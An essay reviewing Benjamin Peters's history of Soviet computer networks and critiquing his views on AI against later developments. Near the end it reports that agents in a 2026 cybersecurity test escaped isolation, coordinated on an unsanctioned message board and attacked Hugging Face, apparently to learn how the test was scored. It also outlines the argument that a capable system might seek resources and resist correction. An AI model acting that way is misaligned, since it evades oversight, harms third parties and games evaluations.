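Much of the argument about infighting was already in Gerovitch's "InterNyet" (2008), which follows the network proposals through what its abstract calls the maze of Party and government agencies. Gerovitch found that officials slowed the reform to a halt with endless reviews and reorganisations. The reformers' basic problem, as he saw it, was that they hoped to change the government with a tool whose uses the government would decide. Peters makes the same point when he says that they needed the support of the system they meant to reform. Peters also helped Gerovitch, who thanks him in the 2009 essay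 for sharing his archival findings.

Peters adds a much fuller account of Glushkov and his colleagues, continues the story to 1989, and offers a general theory of why the officials behaved as they did. He disagrees on this last point with Gerovitch, who writes that computers threatened "the established power hierarchy". Peters doubts that the hierarchy was ever really established.

Gerovitch and Peters also draw different lessons from ARPANET. Gerovitch thinks it succeeded because its aims were modest. It was meant to let research groups share computers, whereas the Soviet cyberneticists wanted to regulate an entire economy and met resistance from everyone with a stake in the old arrangements. On this view a modest Soviet network might have worked, but if Peters is right, it should have met the same rivalries. The evidence seems to me to favour Gerovitch, because Aeroflot had a computerised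 booking network, Sirena, from the early 1970s, and selling airline tickets threatened no minister. Peters could rightly reply that Sirena belonged to a single organisation and so never had to cross the boundaries that stopped OGAS.

### Is ARPANET a fair comparison?

The most obvious objection to the book is that Peters compares two different kinds of thing. ARPANET connected researchers, while OGAS was supposed to run a country's economy. The United States never built an OGAS either, or wanted to. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who sat on a White House panel on Soviet cybernetics in the early 1960s, thought Soviet mathematical planning did no more than American corporations were already doing among themselves. He added that nobody had worked out how to make good use of all the economic data the Soviets were collecting. If he was right, OGAS might have failed even if Garbuzov had supported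 it.

Peters sometimes makes the two projects look more alike than they were. In "The Soviet InterNyet" he writes that the American network was designed to keep scientists' and leaders' computers connected during a nuclear attack. That was the purpose of Paul Baran's earlier work at RAND, but ARPANET, as Gerovitch says, was meant to share computing resources.

The comparison is still worth making if we ask only how each country tried to get rival groups to connect their machines. In the early 1960s the Pentagon's research agency funded computing projects around the country, and each group built a system incompatible with the others. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the programme, wrote to them in 1963 urging them to standardise, and Robert Taylor, who ran it later in the decade, turned the idea into ARPANET. The same office funded all the groups, and it was generous. Marvin Minsky, who worked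 on artificial intelligence at MIT, recalled having more money than he could spend and no committees to answer to. Glushkov had to seek funding from a finance minister who regarded him as a threat. This contrast is the best evidence for Peters's thesis about subsidy and cooperation, and it does not depend on OGAS and ARPANET having the same purpose.

John Gilbey (2016), a computer scientist who reviewed the book for *Times Higher Education*, cautions that commercial networks in the United States and Europe were also a tangle of proprietary tools and half-standards until the 1980s. Incompatible systems were therefore normal for the period, and the West's eventual move away from them is what needs explaining. Gilbey also suggests that ARPANET's launch doomed OGAS, but this is harder to accept because the launch gave Glushkov his best argument for funding.

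### Reviews, prizes and replies

Reviewers have mostly admired the book. Mamali calls it a landmark and the first comprehensive study of the Soviet network projects, though he puts more emphasis on morality than Peters does. He regards Glushkov's dossiers as a structural injustice and thinks freedom of thought separated scientists in open societies from those in closed ones. Elena Maceviciute (2017) praises its range of sources from both sides of the Atlantic and wishes, without much hope, that people who reform science policy would read it. Gilbey found it immersive but wanted more about the technology, and Yee warns readers that it is not about networking technology at all. This omission matters most when Peters dismisses technical backwardness as an explanation, because readers need to know what Soviet machines could do to judge that claim. Ksenia Tatarchenko (2017) reviewed the book for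 historians of science and Ellen Mickiewicz (2017) for Slavic scholars. Mickiewicz paired it with a Russian study of political groups online and stressed how far-sighted the Soviet scientists had been.

Peters's curriculum vitae lists two prizes for the book: the 2017 Wayne S. Vucinich Book Prize, for Slavic studies, and the 2018 Computer History Museum Prize. It also lists an honorable mention in the PROSE Awards, which American publishers give for scholarly books. The publisher's text on the book site Douban also records an honorable mention, in the 2017 category for the history of science, medicine and technology. His university profile overstates the honorable mention by calling it an award.

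Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science at MIT, wrote the most searching review. He admires the research but disputes two of its conclusions. First, he objects to the slogan that feuding socialists behaved like capitalists, because it implies that conflicts of interest belong to capitalism. In his view people compete everywhere, for money under capitalism and for prestige and influence under socialism. He is right, and Soviet ministries also did not set prices, court customers or go bankrupt. The other half of the slogan is no better, since a defence department that pays for research is not practising socialism. Peters could state his thesis more clearly by saying that one funder brought the American groups together and nobody did the same for the Soviet ones.

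Graham's second, more fundamental objection is to Peters's claim that the failure of OGAS was neither natural nor inevitable. Graham answers that rivalry between institutions was part of the Soviet system and that no reform could have removed it. Capitalist economies can get by without much cooperation between institutions, he argues, but a planned economy cannot. He concedes that nobody can prove a counterfactual. But Peters's own theory supports Graham here, because the more completely heterarchy pervaded the Soviet state, the harder it is to believe that OGAS had a real chance. Peters told Hutchings that the same institutional unrest that stopped the network also made it conceivable, since in such a state almost anything seemed possible. That may explain why Glushkov kept trying, but it hardly shows that he could have succeeded.

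In the same interview, Peters replies to critics who support capitalism and critics who support socialism. Supporters of capitalism complain that he gives the socialist state too much credit by treating its failure as a tragedy. He answers that he means "tragedy" in the literary sense, a story that ends in ruin, and is not mourning the Soviet Union. Supporters of socialism complain that his slogan makes socialism possible only inside capitalism. He tells both groups that he reversed the Cold War roles to get beyond them, and that a contest between private markets and public states describes neither the Soviet collapse nor the rise of computer networks.

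Peters takes his alternative from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who contrasted public life with the *oikos*, the ancient Greek household. He extends the household to any institution that guards its own interests, including ministries and corporations, and argues that modern privacy belongs chiefly to these institutions, which keep their boardrooms and war rooms closed while learning more and more about everybody else. This describes something Garbuzov's ministry had in common with a large company, but Peters makes it harder to see by introducing it with a slogan about capitalists and socialists. It also does not answer Graham's question about the planned economy.

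## His views on artificial intelligence

Peters ended his book on Soviet networks by warning about institutions that guard their own interests, and he brings the same suspicion to artificial intelligence. He has set out his views mainly in two short texts for general audiences. He published the first, an essay titled *10 Ways Not to Talk about Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023 in *Wayfare*, a magazine he helps to edit. He gave the second, a keynote, in April 2024 to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members combine Mormon ideas with an interest in extending human abilities through technology.

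### The 2023 essay

Peters's first piece of advice is that writers stop saying "AI", use the full term once, and then name the technique they mean, such as machine translation, character recognition or a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). He writes that most uses of the term are at best "a philosophy that does not know it is philosophy" and at worst, following the historian Thomas Haigh, a brand for attracting investors. He goes on to use "AI" many times in the same essay.

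Peters also uses the word "criti-hype", which he credits in the keynote to Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology. It means criticism of a technology that accepts its promoters' exaggerated claims and so spreads them. For example, a company that says its program will soon outthink everybody and a critic who warns that it will therefore destroy everybody are both telling investors that the program is immensely powerful. Peters calls doomsayers and evangelists two sides of the same coin. He still wants readers to take technology seriously. His example is the Haber-Bosch process for making fertiliser, which helped to feed billions of people and also, he says, sped up gas warfare and climate change, though few people have heard of it.

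Peters distrusts forecasts, especially those that extend an exponential curve far into the future. He accuses effective altruism and long-termism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, of reducing the future to a growth curve. He gives as one example of a forecast to discount IBM on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The example is awkward because the law held for roughly half a century.

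Peters's "best bet" is that most futures will be neither apocalyptic nor utopian. Two points later he writes, without hedging, that AI "won't bring about the apocalypse or the singularity". That is also a long-term prediction, so his reasons for doubting other people's confident predictions apply to it too.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Peters objected that scrupulous companies would pause while unscrupulous ones carried on. This is a sensible worry, and a natural one for a historian of Soviet ministries that would not cooperate. But the letter called for a verifiable pause that covered all the key actors, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. Peters doesn't discuss whether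 governments could have imposed it.

Peters would rather people worried about harms already under way. Machine translation garbles immigrants' paperwork, and "grief bots" make money from mourning. More than a hundred thousand people, often badly paid, sift toxic material by hand. The devices need cobalt from a few places and electricity that often comes from coal. Developers focus on only a few of the roughly 6,000 living languages. He also asks readers to notice how often men dominate the conversation, and he closes most of his ten points by asking who benefits.

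### People using statistical tools

In his keynote *Alt.AI*, Peters (2024) defines artificial intelligence as people using statistical tools, which others then combine with a crude philosophy about surpassing humanity and with "techno-capitalism". He turns to Russia and the Soviet Union to see what the tools look like without these additions. He says the word "AI" has more to do with PowerPoint than with the programming language Python.

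His genealogy has four main figures, beginning with Nikolai Lobachevsky, who rejected Euclid's fifth postulate. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one line through the point that never meets the first, but Lobachevsky allowed more than one. Peters dates the idea to December 1829, which fits when it was published, although Lobachevsky had presented it in Kazan in 1826. For his Mormon audience, Peters pairs it with Joseph Smith's founding of a church in April 1830.

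The talk also credits Lobachevsky with elliptical geometry, which has no parallel lines, though Bernhard Riemann introduced it in the 1850s. Peters's larger claim is that Lobachevsky taught the modern world to think about "complex spaces", and that AI operates in one. But a space can be complex because it is curved, as Lobachevsky's is, or because it has many dimensions. Language models represent words as points in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and these spaces are usually Euclidean.

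Andrei Kolmogorov set out axioms for probability in 1933. He began with a set of possible outcomes, treated an event as a collection of those outcomes, and gave each event a number between 0 and 1. Two dice have 36 outcomes, and the event "the total is seven" contains six of them, so its probability is 1/6. Peters concludes that modern probability deals with many imagined futures, whereas the older "frequentist" kind measures one real world, but this doesn't follow from the axioms. They work equally well for frequentists, and Kolmogorov himself explained their connection with experiment in terms of frequencies.

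Peters also thinks the many futures help to explain why language models "hallucinate", or "concoct", as he prefers to say. A model that has learnt that France gave a statue to a new country, and that Lithuania is a newly independent country, might combine the two and produce the false claim that France gave Lithuania a television tower. The example illustrates well how a plausible pattern can yield a falsehood, but Kolmogorov's axioms don't explain the error, because they apply equally to a weather forecast or to a model that outputs "I don't know".

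In the talk, Peters says that Kolmogorov modelled infinite futures while the state was forcing him to testify against his former teacher, Nikolai Luzin, and the KGB was blackmailing him over his relationship with another mathematician. Kolmogorov did live through a frightening decade, but the hearings against Luzin took place in 1936, three years after Kolmogorov's book came out, so they cannot have shaped its axioms. The KGB did not exist under that name until 1954.

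The last of the four is Kateryna Yushchenko, who led programmers in Kyiv working on the MESM, an early computer with about 6,000 vacuum tubes that performed about fifty operations a second. Peters credits her with indirect addressing, now better known as the pointer. If memory cell 10 contains the number 57, an indirect instruction to "add what cell 10 points to" fetches the contents of cell 57. If the program changes the 57 to 58, the same instruction works on the next item in a list. Yushchenko published her work on this in 1955, nine years before the American Harold Lawson's pointers. Her work deserves to be better known, though Manchester's Mark 1 computer already had registers that did part of the same job in 1949. But pointers are useful in almost all software and aren't statistical, so she belongs to the history of programming more than to AI as Peters defines it.

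### Markov and *Eugene Onegin*

Andrei Markov is the strongest link in the genealogy. His work grew out of a quarrel with Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician loyal to the tsar and the Orthodox Church. The law of large numbers states that averages over many events become stable, as the share of heads does over many coin tosses. Nekrasov believed the law held only if the events were independent. Yearly figures for crime, marriage and the like were steady, so he concluded that people's acts must be independent of one another and took this as evidence of free will.

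Markov proved that averages can settle even when each event depends on the one before. Peters dates this reply to 1905, a year of revolution, but Markov published it in 1906. He also leaves out of his talk the point in dispute, which was independence. A random process in which the chances of the next step depend only on the present state is now called a Markov chain. Peters illustrates it with a drunkard in a St Petersburg square, whose next step depends on where he is standing and not on how he got there.

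In 1913 Markov tried the idea on literature. He took the first 20,000 letters of *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse, leaving out spaces, punctuation and two letters that have no sound of their own. He sorted them by hand into vowels and consonants and found 8,638 vowels, or 43.2 percent. He counted 1,104 pairs of adjacent vowels, far fewer than the roughly 3,730 the text would contain if each letter were independent of the last.

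The chance of a vowel was therefore 12.8 percent after another vowel and 66.3 percent after a consonant. In a chain with these two probabilities, the long-run share of vowels, *p*, has to satisfy

*p* = 0.128*p* + 0.663(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.432. The agreement with the count is only bookkeeping, because all the figures come from the same letters. The important part is the theorem Markov had already proved, that such a chain settles at the same share wherever it starts. Starting from a vowel, the chance of a vowel is 13 percent one letter later, 59 percent after two letters and 34 percent after three, and it keeps swinging more and more narrowly around 43. Dependence and a stable average can exist together, so Nekrasov's argument for free will fails.

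Markov counted letters in Pushkin's writing because he wanted an example of dependent events, and he later did the same with 100,000 letters of text by the less celebrated Sergei Aksakov. Peters, however, says that the Pushkin count was meant to demonstrate the poet's genius.

A language model also learns from text how likely each possible next item is. It writes by repeatedly choosing an item and adding it to the text. Markov only described an existing text. Claude Shannon used similar chains to generate imitation English in 1948, a step Peters skips in his talk.

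Markov's count distinguished two kinds of letter and looked back one place, while a language model distinguishes tens of thousands of words and word fragments and may take many thousands of earlier ones into account. Nobody could do this with a table of counts. With 50,000 fragments, a table covering just the two previous fragments would need 2.5 billion rows, most of them for pairs that hardly ever occur. A neural network instead adjusts one set of numbers that it uses for every context, so it can continue a sentence that nobody has written before. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers, which has no counterpart in Markov's count.

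A language model is still formally a Markov chain if we treat all the text it can take into account as its "present state", but we learn very little from this description about what the model can do.

### What Soviet researchers called AI

A bigger problem with the genealogy than its dates is that the Soviet researchers who called their work AI deliberately distinguished it from statistical learning. Olessia Kirtchik studied them in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023), using the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They mostly wanted to control large systems, such as a seaport or the national economy, that nobody could describe fully in equations. Their leading theorist, Dmitry Pospelov, worked with verbal categories such as "very far" and "quite far", and borrowed from the study of fairy tales. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their theory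 of statistical learning, did not belong to the academy's AI bodies.

So most Soviet researchers who called their work AI were not using statistical tools. Peters could reply that he is tracing the ancestors of today's AI, whatever they were called, and Kirtchik does list Markov and Kolmogorov among the sources that Soviet cybernetics drew on. But then he cannot use Soviet AI as his example of the same activity without capitalism.

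The "people" half of his definition has much better support. In 1985 Germogen Pospelov, Dmitry's namesake and the field's chief organiser, wrote that a chess tournament with a computer was really a tournament between programmers. A year later he told the academy that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", while asking it for a council on AI. This strongly supports Peters's view of the term as a fund-raising device. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 young mathematicians pass ones and zeros around a stadium and unknowingly translate a Portuguese phrase. Dneprov concluded that imitating thought is not thinking, nearly twenty years before the American philosopher John Searle made a similar argument with his "Chinese room".

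Kolmogorov, one of the four heroes of Peters's modest history, was less sure. In 1961 he argued that science could in principle model the mind, and that systems of very many parts, each doing only arithmetic, "can acquire qualitatively new properties". He was sceptical about the machines of his day but left open the possibility of much more ambitious ones.

Peters's view had been closer to Kirtchik's account a year before the keynote. In the abstract of a May 2023 lecture, *Neither Good nor Old-Fashioned*, he promised a study of smart technologies that people did not imagine in human form. In the keynote, he also suggests that the Soviet collapse, after seventy years of statistical government, was a kind of local AI apocalypse. His book is evidence against this, since it shows that the Soviet Union never built the network meant to run its economy.

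### Test scores and growth curves

The essay and the keynote predate the events of 2026, which bear on several of their claims. In 2023 Peters played down language models' good scores on law school exams, saying that developers had trained the models on public exam data. He may have been right about those exams, since such contamination is a real problem for tests, but it cannot explain a proof that nobody had found before.

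On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant of a large grid is still fairly quick to compute. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Both have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. The models had learnt from earlier mathematics, as mathematicians do, but had no existing answer to memorise.

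Peters's distrust of exponential curves has also held up poorly in the short run. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This was about an hour in March 2025, when METR estimated that it was doubling about every seven months. Extending that curve to November 2026 would have underestimated progress. It gives about seven hours, whereas *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

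The tasks are largely software, and completing half of them does not make a system reliable. Peters's warning also still makes sense over longer periods. Ten more years at the present rate would multiply the time horizon by about ten billion, to tasks that would take a person some thirty million years, and it is unclear what that would mean. But he advised readers to discount exponential analyses in general, and anyone who did so in 2025 would have been surprised by 2026.

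### Catastrophic risk

Peters says that computers are not brains, and in a chapter on the analogy between them, he calls it central to predictions of superintelligence. The best case for worrying about catastrophe does not depend on that analogy, because a dangerous system need not resemble a brain, be conscious or hate anyone. It would have to be very good at achieving goals, have goals that differ from what its developers intended, and have enough access to act on them. Developers shape systems by rewarding results, and they have no reliable way to check which goals the training has produced. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them. If people could no longer correct it, they might not get a second chance, and even a modest probability of that would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

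Some people close to the technology don't think the probability is small. *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google, said this was not an unreasonable estimate. The newsletter also raises the question of whether such warnings are hype, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. The media critic Jeff Jarvis goes further than Peters, arguing in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026) that "doomers" predict disaster to claim control of the technology for themselves.

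That is a reason to check what companies say, but someone with a motive to make a claim may still be right. Not everyone has the same motive, either. Hinton no longer works for Google, and Peters's essay praises Hinton's laboratory as an example of patient work that succeeded.

There is now also evidence that does not depend on forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

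The agents' attack on Hugging Face was far from an apocalypse, and it doesn't show whether Hubinger's number is right. It does count against Peters's claim that abuses of technology come from how organisations exploit people. OpenAI set the test and failed to contain it, so people are responsible, as Peters would insist. But nobody told the agents to attack, and "people using statistical tools" is a poor description of what happened. A theory of AI risk has to account for both owners' bad choices and actions by AI systems that their owners didn't choose.

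His advice about vague terms has held up much better. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that "AI" doesn't refer to one coherent thing, and that protesting it as if it did reinforces corporate hype. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) declines to define the term and studies how people use it instead. People who fear catastrophe can use his advice too. "Can these agents communicate when their developer thinks they can't?" is a better question than "Is AI dangerous?", and METR was able to answer it.

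Peters's points about labour and materials also hold, because a proof or a time horizon doesn't change what a content moderator earns or where cobalt comes from. He is less convincing when he says that long-term predictions "almost always divert attention from current solvable problems", because people worried about different harms worked together in at least one campaign, the 2026 midterm elections. Jarvis agrees with *Politico* that safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates united against AI companies and their data centres in that campaign.

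### The planned books

Peters has been planning a book on these subjects for years. After his 2017 prize, he told Hutchings that his next manuscript was *Outsmarted: How the Global North Mistook Smart Media for Intelligence*, a largely Slavic history of how the media became "so smart and at once so toxic". In March 2018 he also presented a book project called *The Computer Is Not a Brain*.

Peters's March 2025 curriculum vitae does not list *Outsmarted* among his books. It lists *The Computer Is Not a Brain*, now subtitled *The Soviet Prehistory to Artificial Intelligence*, as in development. He may have combined the two projects. A third book, *AI Media Theory: A History, A Philosophy, A Critique*, was in early development.

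The same document lists a chapter, "How Not to Talk about (the Philosophy of) AI", as submitted to a collection that he expected Routledge to publish. Springer published the collection, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), edited by Pantsar, Stjernfelt and Gramelsberger. A bookseller's listing names only four of its chapters, none of them his, so it does not show whether his was included. In November 2025 Peters still described himself on Bluesky as "writing on (post-)Soviet AI".
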